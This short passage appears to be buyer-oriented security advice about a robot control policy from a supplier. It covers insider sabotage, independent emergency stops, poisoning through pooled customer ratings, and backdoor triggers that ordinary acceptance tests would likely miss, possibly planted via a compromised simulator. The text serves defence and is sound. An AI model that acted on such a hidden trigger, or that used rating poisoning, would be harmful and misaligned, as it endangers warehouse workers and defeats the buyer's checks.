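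A worker who wants to cause trouble probably won't compute an attack, because ordinary sabotage, such as leaving a pallet across an aisle, is easier. An emergency stop that works independently of the policy protects people in both cases, as long as stopping is safe.

If the supplier pools ratings from all its customers, an employee in another customer's warehouse can influence these fifty robots too. The buyer can ask whether the supplier pools ratings, and whether it limits how much any one person or site contributes.

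An ordinary acceptance test would probably miss a backdoor. The supplier could run the policy in a second simulator, and the buyer could put odd objects in front of a real robot, but neither test is likely to find the trigger by chance. Knowing the reward function wouldn't help much in finding it. The simulator's name and version would be more useful to the buyer, who could then tell whether a warning about a compromised simulator applies to their policy.
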